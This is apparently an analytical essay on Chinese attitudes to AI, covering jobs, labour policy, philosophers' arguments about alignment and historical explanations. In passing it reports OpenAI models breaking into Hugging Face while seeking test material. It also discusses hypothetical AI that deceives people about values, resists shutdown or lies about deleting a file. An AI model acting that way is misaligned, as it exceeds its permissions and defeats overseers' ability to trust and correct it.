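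Chen then adds an ending in which China's cheap electricity and models let it sell American users enormous quantities of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Washington accuses China of supplying the "intellectual weapons" that wrecked the American economy. China replies that the United States did much the same in the First World War and grew rich from it.

### How much protection Chen's China has

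Nearly every Chinese strength in the piece is something Chinese businesspeople complain about, so the English-language reader who called it "self-congratulatory" missed most of the joke. Chen writes that white-collar workers are safe from AI partly because the pandemic had already pushed so many of them into gig work, and shells rarely land in the same crater twice. He describes the loss of white-collar income as an "immune response" that removes the diseased part of the economy. Asterisk quotes the economist Nie Huihua making a very similar comparison, between the layoffs of the 1990s and major surgery without which the patient would have died.

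The underlying argument is that AI's effect on jobs depends on how an economy is organised as well as on what AI can do. It is a good argument, and it explains how high AI use might coexist with few layoffs. Chen's office workers use AI to finish their spreadsheets faster, but no one connects AI to decision-making, and leaders still make decisions after hearing a report in person.

His figures are less reassuring than he suggests. A bookkeeper or customer service clerk in a private company is neither a factory worker nor, by Chen's definition, clearly a "true" white-collar worker, and such routine jobs may be among the easiest to automate. Factory workers' jobs are safe only while robots remain clumsy, and China is working hard to make robots more capable in its training camps, though that may well take longer than the two years the scenario needs.

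Chen says almost nothing about welfare and mentions no unemployment benefit, pension or retraining programme. In his account, the state protects people mainly by continuing to employ them. If private companies cut staff and their former employees spend less, tax revenue will fall and the state will find it harder to afford those salaries. Chen's only real reference to public finances is a joke that a tax on foreign income saved Chinese investors from the crash by discouraging them from buying American shares beforehand.

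The parody also leaves out superintelligence. AI in Chen's 2028 is roughly a better version of today's, and paperwork, walled-off apps and a boss who prefers conversation are enough to stop it. These obstacles would slow any AI that needs permission to work inside a company, but they wouldn't do much to protect that company from a rival run entirely by AI.

### Who should pay for lost jobs

Chinese institutions differ on who should bear the loss when AI takes someone's job. State media that compare worried taxi drivers to Luddites leave the loss with the worker. A Chinese court placed it on the employer by ruling that a company could not legally fire a man because AI had taken his job. Wang reports that the case was widely discussed as an example of balancing innovation with labour protection.

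The ruling helps people who have an employer they can sue, but not graduates who are never hired because AI does the entry-level work, or drivers who get their orders through an app. With youth unemployment near 17 per cent, the graduates may be the larger problem, and making firing harder could make companies more reluctant to hire.

The central government has begun to take responsibility for AI's effect on employment. In January 2026 the state news agency reported that an action plan on AI and employment would come out soon, according to The New York Times. An obvious precedent is the re-employment centres of 1998, which offered laid-off state workers living allowances, basic social security and training. The government also gave tax breaks to companies that hired these workers, and in 1999 it introduced a minimum income for city residents.

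According to Asterisk, much of this worked badly. The funds were often too small or never arrived, and one local official embezzled the subsidies of 556 workers. Most of those laid off were in their forties and fifties, while the new employers wanted graduates or young migrants who would accept lower pay. The government also expanded the universities, partly to keep young people out of the job market for a few years, and eventually produced more graduates than there were suitable jobs. Many of today's unemployed young people are already graduates, so the government can hardly keep them out of the job market the same way.

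## Which cultural and historical stories are used, and how much they explain

Cultural and historical stories can be used to support opposite claims about Chinese attitudes to AI. A writer who thinks the Chinese are calm about AI can quote a Daoist classic, and one who thinks they are anxious can point to the Opium War. When a Chinese philosopher uses an old text to argue about AI, that is evidence of what he thinks. An outsider's claim that the same text explains the attitudes of 1.4 billion people is a hypothesis that needs testing.

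### Zhao Tingyang's case against alignment

Zhao Tingyang (赵汀阳), a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is best known for reviving the idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven", as a political order that would include the whole world. Most people who worry about superintelligence fear that developers will fail to align it with human values. Zhao fears that they will succeed. He said so in a talk at Tsinghua University in June 2025, and The Paper published the transcript in July. A forum user, nfultz (2026), reposted an English translation of the central passage, which makes this argument:

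1. Human nature is selfish, greedy and cruel, which makes humans the most dangerous species. Almost all religions tell people to restrain their desires, and Zhao thinks this is no accident.
2. An AI aligned with human values would imitate humans.
3. AI has no selfish genes of its own, so it starts out closer to being good by nature than people do.
4. Aligning AI could therefore make it dangerous, and the attempt carries a risk of "human species suicide".

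The idea that human nature is good comes from the Confucian thinker Mencius, and generations of Chinese children learned it from a primer. Zhao thinks the idea describes machines better than people.

Zhao has held part of this view for years. In the abstract of a journal article, he wrote that AI would be most dangerous if it could learn human desires, emotions and values, because all hostility is based on desires and values (Zhao, 2019). He also thought the danger came from self-consciousness, not ability. In his view, an AI that could reflect on its own system could give itself new rules, and if it also invented a language as powerful as a human one, it could do anything it wanted.

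The third premise is the weakest. Language models learn from human writing before anyone tries to align them, so they have already absorbed a good deal of greed and cruelty. Alignment is partly an attempt to suppress these traits. AI can also be dangerous without human vices. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were only looking for material about a test.

Zhao's own earlier work seems to accept that a superintelligence might not be good by nature. Jeffrey Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* summarises an essay in which Zhao sets out safety conditions for superintelligence. One is a boundless supply of energy, so that people and machines need not compete for it. Another is a kind of bomb inside the AI that destroys it if it tries to modify its own programming.

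The first premise conflates what people do with what they approve of. If almost all religions demand restraint, restraint is a human value too, and an AI aligned with that value might be safer than one that copied people's behaviour. One reply to nfultz made the political objection that arguing from human wickedness comes close to saying people deserve to lose power.

### Liu Yongmou and the machine-heart

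Liu Yongmou (刘永谋), a philosopher of technology at Renmin University, has the opposite worry to Zhao's. Bertrand (2026), in *What's left for us after AI?*, quotes him as saying that humanity's biggest problem is people becoming like machines (人的机器化), not machines becoming like people (机器的人化).

Liu claims that people are becoming more like machines, and there is some everyday evidence for this. Wang Huanchao, a researcher at Tencent's research institute, describes schoolteachers who find that pupils' essays increasingly resemble ChatGPT's, even when nobody has copied anything. The teachers call these pupils "reheated humans". Liu also claims that this change matters more than anything a human-like machine might do. That is harder to defend if superintelligence is possible, because it might cause human extinction, which is irreversible, while people can recover from mechanical habits.

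Bertrand compares Liu's worry to a story in the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic. An old gardener waters his vegetables by hauling water from a well, jar by jar. When a visitor tells him about a labour-saving device, he refuses it, saying that people who use machines develop a 机心, a scheming, calculating "machine-heart". The comparison is a good one, but the sentence Bertrand quotes doesn't show whether Liu got the idea from the *Zhuangzi* or from modern factories.

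Zhao and Liu also agree more than their slogans suggest. Zhao has warned, as Liu might, that people can at least fight the bad consequences of AI, but that "humanity may die of all the good things AI creates".

### What Marxists think machines lack

Wang Weiguang (王伟光), a senior Marxist theorist and a member of the standing committee of China's top political advisory body, gave the fullest recent Marxist account of machine intelligence in two talks in 2026. The journal *Marxist Philosophy* published them as an article, which Cowhig translated in November. Its abstract contains these steps:

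1. Human thought reflects people's social existence and is a product of what they do in society and history.
2. AI lacks the social character, grounding in practice, history, culture and self-awareness of human thought, so the two differ in essence.
3. AI can nevertheless greatly surpass human thought and replace it in more and more activities.
4. Human thought also keeps developing, so AI will get closer to the functions of the brain but will find it difficult to replace human thought completely.
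5. The social system in which people invent and use AI limits and influences it.
6. Humanity was able to create AI and "will surely also be capable of controlling it".

The third step leaves most of the American essays' case intact, because Aschenbrenner claims only that AI will do research better than people, not that it will have a social history. The fourth step holds only if human thought improves fast enough to stay ahead of AI, which is doubtful if models improve every few months.

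The last step doesn't follow from the others, and it is an odd claim for a Marxist to make. The idea that workers create capital and then come to be ruled by it is central to Marx's work. By the same reasoning, engineers could presumably lose control of what they build.

Another Marxist argument is that owners, rather than machines, are to blame for the harm machines do. In *Capital*, Marx distinguished machinery, which can shorten the working day, from its use by capitalists, which lengthened it. Wang Shuixing, in *The Internal Logic of Intelligent Society, a Community with a Shared Future*, makes the same distinction between AI and its application. He thinks the productive forces of the intelligent age could give everyone a dignified life, depending on how people apply AI. This argument is more useful than Wang Weiguang's for understanding jobs and inequality, but neither explains how any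 owner, private or public, would control a system that resisted being switched off.

Chinese philosophers also dispute the Marxist view of AI as a product that stays under its makers' control. Yang Qingfeng (杨庆峰) of Fudan University, writing in the Chinese edition of *Social Sciences in China* in late 2025, rejects the idea that AI develops continuously from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence. He compares it to a rock with cracks that have not yet split it. One crack is the change from a tool to an agent, and another is the point at which a superintelligent agent becomes a subject that knows things. Yang argues that people will then face something new and other than themselves, while Wang holds that they will still face something they made.

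### More disagreement about human values

Zhao is only one of several Chinese critics of alignment, and they criticise it for incompatible reasons. Wang Huanchao wrote an essay that Zilan Qian published in English. Wang, in *Value alignment is a pseudo-concept*, rejects three assumptions behind it:

- Values can be defined. Wang follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that ultimate values such as liberty and equality conflict and have no common measure.
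- Humanity has a single representative. In practice, a few private companies on the American West Coast choose values for everyone, which he calls "value ghostwriting".
- Influence goes only one way. One AI system can talk to hundreds of millions of people, so it changes the values it is supposed to copy.

Wang calls the result "alignment theatre", meaning that it reduces people's anxiety about AI without reducing the risk. He would replace alignment with public deliberation, and wants companies to say who drafted their documents on values and to account for their spending on alignment as they do for products. Qian thinks Wang is too harsh on alignment researchers. Wang's first point also proves less than he thinks, because people who can't agree on what justice is can still agree that an AI should not lie about having deleted a file, and much alignment work is about behaviour of that kind.

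Sun and Wang, of Southeast University in Nanjing, describe in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm* how AI could change human values, a process they call "reverse value alignment" (逆向价值对齐). In its three stages, AI deceives people about values, people give up authority to it, and its values finally colonise theirs. Sun and Wang propose treating both humans and AI as subjects and seeking a balance between them. Wang Weiguang would presumably object, since he denies that AI has the self-awareness of a subject.

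Han Shuifa of Peking University is more optimistic. In *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the age of AI"), Han (韩水法, 2019) accepts that a superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even exterminate people, but he expects people to improve their own intellect as they build better machines, and to take part consciously in their own evolution. He complains that popular opinion is contradictory because people deny that human nature must change, then despair of keeping up with AI.

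| Thinker | Main worry about AI | Would alignment with human values help? |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Superintelligence with the wrong goals | Yes, but nobody knows how to do it |
| Zhao | AI that imitates people | No, it could make AI dangerous |
| Wang Huanchao | A few companies that choose values for everyone | No, there is no agreed set of values to copy |
| Sun and Wang | AI's values that replace human ones | Not while people treat AI only as a tool |
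| Liu Yongmou | People who become like machines | Probably not much |

Zeng fears that alignment will fail, while Zhao fears that it will work. Both work for Chinese state academies and have appeared in state media, so a theory of "the Chinese view" of AI cannot account for both of their positions.

### Salt, bombs and a dark forest

Xi Jinping's Shanghai speech of July 2026 refers to the salt and iron debates of 81 BC. The Han court invited scholars to argue with officials about the state monopolies on salt and iron, which an earlier emperor had set up to help pay for his wars. The officials said the monopolies paid for defence and restrained powerful families. The scholars replied that a government should not compete with its people for profit, but both monopolies largely survived.

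Xi's reference to *Discourses on Salt and Iron*, the book that records the debates, is poor evidence of what he wants to do about AI. Either side of the debates could be read as a message about AI. The officials' case suits a state that wants control of a strategic technology, and the scholars' case suits Xi's complaint about domination by one country. But the book is also a source of maxims, and Xi may only have wanted a good sentence. He had quoted it at the Boao Forum in 2013 for a line about wise people changing with the times.

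"Two bombs, one satellite" (两弹一星), the state programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and, in 1970, its first satellite, explains more about policy. In March 2023 Zhu Songchun proposed to the national political advisory body that China give general AI the same strategic importance. Americans who want a national AI project usually compare it to the Manhattan Project. China was the fifth country to test an atomic bomb, but the Chinese still remember their programme as a triumph because it made them harder for bigger powers to threaten. The comparison therefore supports a large state effort without implying that only the first to finish benefits. However, Zhu was only giving advice, and Beijing has not set up an AI programme of that kind.

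Documented cases of Chinese officials or laboratory heads applying the "dark forest" to AI are hard to find, though it would be an obvious story for Chinese people who believe in a race. It comes from a novel of that name by Liu Cixin, China's best-known science fiction writer. In the novel, civilisations in space can't know one another's intentions, and any of them might suddenly make a huge technological leap, so the safest policy is to destroy every other civilisation on sight. This is close to the reasoning behind decisive strategic advantage. The DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu chose a foreign image of a terrible future, *Cyberpunk 2077*, which a Polish studio based on an American game.

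He is fairly typical in using Western references. AI Era used the sword of Damocles, Zhong Yan used Bostrom's paperclip example on Qiushi's website, and Wang Huanchao cites Berlin, John Rawls and Walter Benjamin to argue against alignment. Even an explicit appeal to "Eastern wisdom" can rely on Western ideas. Chen Yun (陈云), writing in a Chinese science journal in 2025, recommends it as a way to balance the anxieties of modern life and to get beyond both technological utopia and doomsday, but the article takes its framework from the German sociologist Max Weber and ends by calling for a new Renaissance.

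### Stories that outsiders tell

In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Bing Song says she thinks parts of Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism help explain why some Chinese philosophers are less alarmed about AI than Western ones. She also says that many have expressed deep concern about the loss of human autonomy and free will. Her account is more careful than a popular explanation outside China, which is that the Chinese don't expect machines to end the world because their culture treats AI as part of nature and has no apocalypse. Song runs the Berggruen Institute's China Center in Beijing and writes in English for an American magazine, so she is an insider explaining China to outsiders.

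Retellings of Song's argument tend to leave out the word "some", but the philosophers her centre brought together hold a wide range of views. Their two years of discussions led to a Chinese book, whose chapters are listed by the Berggruen Institute. In his chapter, Zhao calls the endless advance of technology a dangerous gamble, while He Huaihong proposes thinking about AI from the viewpoint of the Axial Age, when Confucius and the Greek philosophers lived.

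The claim about the apocalypse is historically wrong. In a famous myth, ten suns rise together and scorch the earth until the archer Hou Yi shoots down nine of them. Chinese Buddhists wrote about an age when the Buddha's teaching would decay, and rebels of the White Lotus sects expected a new Buddha to replace a corrupt world. Modern Chinese also has an ordinary word for doomsday, 末日, which the Global Times used in the headline that Cowhig translated. That headline reported an American's fears, so it doesn't show that Chinese people share them, but its editors evidently expected readers to understand the word.

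Bertrand explains the supposed Chinese calm differently. He argues that Westerners see intelligence as the core of being human, so an intelligent machine threatens their sense of what they are, whereas Confucians define a human being by 仁 (benevolence). Han, a Peking University philosopher, fits this theory poorly, because he opens his abstract by calling AI and gene editing a huge challenge to human intellect and its unrivalled position.

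Bertrand also mentions a tree in Daoist literature that survived because it was useless, and asks whether people whom AI makes useless might be saved the same way. This idea predicts Chinese behaviour badly. Qian (2026) recounts in *Boarding China's Last Bus* that people who had seen the layoffs of the 1990s went to great lengths to stay useful.

Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk has said that science fiction shaped the Americans who are building AI. He may well be right, and this could explain why some of them expected superintelligence before there was much evidence for it. But it doesn't explain a difference from China, because many Chinese engineers clearly grew up with such stories too.

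### National rescue and national insecurity

*Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) gives a historical explanation, starting with murals in a Beijing underground station that opened in 1984. One shows Hou Yi and his arrows, and the one opposite shows the compass, gunpowder, paper and printing. Under Mao the state had persecuted scientists and, during the Cultural Revolution, closed schools and universities. Deng Xiaoping then made science and technology the main driver of agriculture, industry and defence. Over the next four decades the economy grew about a hundredfold.

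Bequelin thinks this left the Chinese with an unusual confidence in progress, because progress meant a better flat, a hospital and a train for most of them. The state credits science with rescuing the country from foreign aggression and internal collapse. It also needs to control a huge, rapidly changing society and allows no independent organisation to push back. On this account, a pause in AI looks like giving up what saved China, while tighter control looks natural.

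This explanation is better than an appeal to Daoism because it specifies who learned what, and when. It also shows how quickly attitudes can change, since China went from persecuting scientists to relying on them within a few years. But official confidence in science has been fairly constant since 1978, so it can help explain why Beijing dislikes slowing down, but not why the Party loosened AI rules in some years and tightened them in others.

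The other historical story is about humiliation. *On Social Reality in China* (alkjash, 2026), a LessWrong essay of 1 October, was written to help people who want to spread concern about AI safety in China. It describes Chinese nationalism as collective insecurity. According to the essay, Western colonisers, the Opium War and Japanese atrocities crippled China, and many Chinese believe that the world still sees them as weak. The essay names three other differences: the artificiality of Chinese social media, the importance of shame and "face", and a deep cynicism about human nature.

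The author, who left China at age four, calls all this "intuitions and anecdotes". They draw mainly on their parents' generation of immigrants and on Chinese dramas, web novels, games and comics, and they warn of a massive generational gap. Chinese dramas and games need official approval before release, so some of what looks like culture in them may reflect regulators' preferences.

The insecurity story fits the reaction to Amodei, who asked China to accept second place in a technology its leaders consider vital, but any government might refuse that request. India never fought an Opium War, yet it has often objected to treaties that let other countries keep an advantage. The story may explain the anger in the comments under Liu Shengyu's post better than it explains the refusal.

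### Culture against its rivals

Old traditions probably do not determine what the Chinese think of AI. If they did, opinions should be fairly similar within China, different from those in countries with other traditions, and slow to change. But the philosophers above disagree with one another, and polls find Indians about as excited by AI as the Chinese. Party theory journals also went from calling AI a mere production tool in June 2026 to warning about human survival in November.

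The rival explanations work better than the cultural ones, though each covers only part of the subject. Censorship explains many of the omissions that AI Frontiers found, without any need to appeal to Confucian thought. But censors let Zeng talk about extinction and Zhao about species suicide, so censorship can't be why other people don't discuss these risks.

Material interest explains much of what companies say. According to Qian, it also explains why a country short of chips would hope to achieve intelligence through robots. It explains less of what philosophers say, because they have little commercial stake.

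Policy incentives best explain what officials say. The state security minister's September essay, for example, put social stability first. His second concern was cyberthreats, and the Straits Times column on the essay gives a recent reason for it. That month Calif, a Californian security company, showed how AI tools could help attackers carry out a major breach of WeChat, on which much of daily life in China depends. Tencent has dealt with the flaw. An American security chief would have worried about an equivalent attack on American phones, so Chinese philosophy isn't needed to explain the minister's concern.

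Culture still has some influence on what persuades people. An official who wants to encourage AI but keep it under control can compare it to a thousand-li horse, and Chinese audiences will understand. A proposal that reminds them of foreign powers dictating terms to China will start at a disadvantage. These effects on wording and reception matter when translating AI safety material into Chinese, but they are much weaker evidence of what the Chinese government will decide.

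### How official opinion on climate changed

Chinese views of climate change are a useful comparison because they changed within a few years. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) writes that the government took the science seriously from the start but regarded binding limits as a trap. China helped found the UN's climate science panel in 1988. At home, factories were growing so fast that peak demand for electricity often exceeded supply by 10 to 20 per cent. In 2007 President Hu Jintao said that developed countries should cut emissions first and that developing countries' priority was economic growth.

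Some influential commentators went further and alleged a "low-carbon conspiracy" (低碳阴谋), in which the West used climate change to hold China back. In September 2026, the Global Times made almost exactly the same argument about American calls to slow AI.

Chan thinks the change began with a four-year study by twelve Chinese government agencies of how climate change would affect China. It reported in 2006 that climate change already threatened ecosystems and food security, partly through worse droughts. In 2011 clean technology became a core part of the Five-Year Plan, and talk of a conspiracy faded, though Chan allows that censors may have contributed to this. Chinese culture can't have changed much between 2006 and 2011, so something else must have changed official opinion.

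Belief is a less certain explanation. Hu gave his speech after the study came out, so the findings did not change China's bargaining position at once. Chan's best evidence of belief is that China is trying to move away from coal, which it has in abundance, and to cut emissions from steel, aluminium and cement. He argues that it would do neither if it cared only about energy security. But cleaner air in Beijing and exports of solar panels are also good reasons, and China has kept building coal plants. *An Accidental Climate Revolution* (2026), an essay by Iza Ding and Deborah Seligsohn, rejects the idea of Chinese climate leadership and describes a "mundane path" to global transformation. If they are right, China did a great deal about the climate without its leaders needing to change their beliefs, which would weaken the cultural explanation just as much as the one based on belief.

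Chan concludes that Beijing will take large AI risks seriously once it sees them as a danger to China rather than a foreign demand, even if it doesn't expect AGI soon. Zeng Yi made the comparison with climate years earlier. In May 2023 he told Shen Qiusha (沈湫莎, 2023) of the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao that AI's potential threat was as important as the climate crisis and perhaps more urgent. He had just signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause, but thought six months would not be enough.

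The parallel is weakest on evidence. Twelve agencies could measure droughts and harvests, and the damage worsened slowly enough for them to spend four years on the study. A similar study of AI could measure fraud, hacking and accidents with agents, and a demonstration like the one against WeChat would be strong opening evidence. Measuring the risks of a superintelligence that nobody has built would be much harder. A Chinese report of this kind might therefore persuade Beijing to defend its hospitals and banks against AI without convincing it that anyone should slow down.
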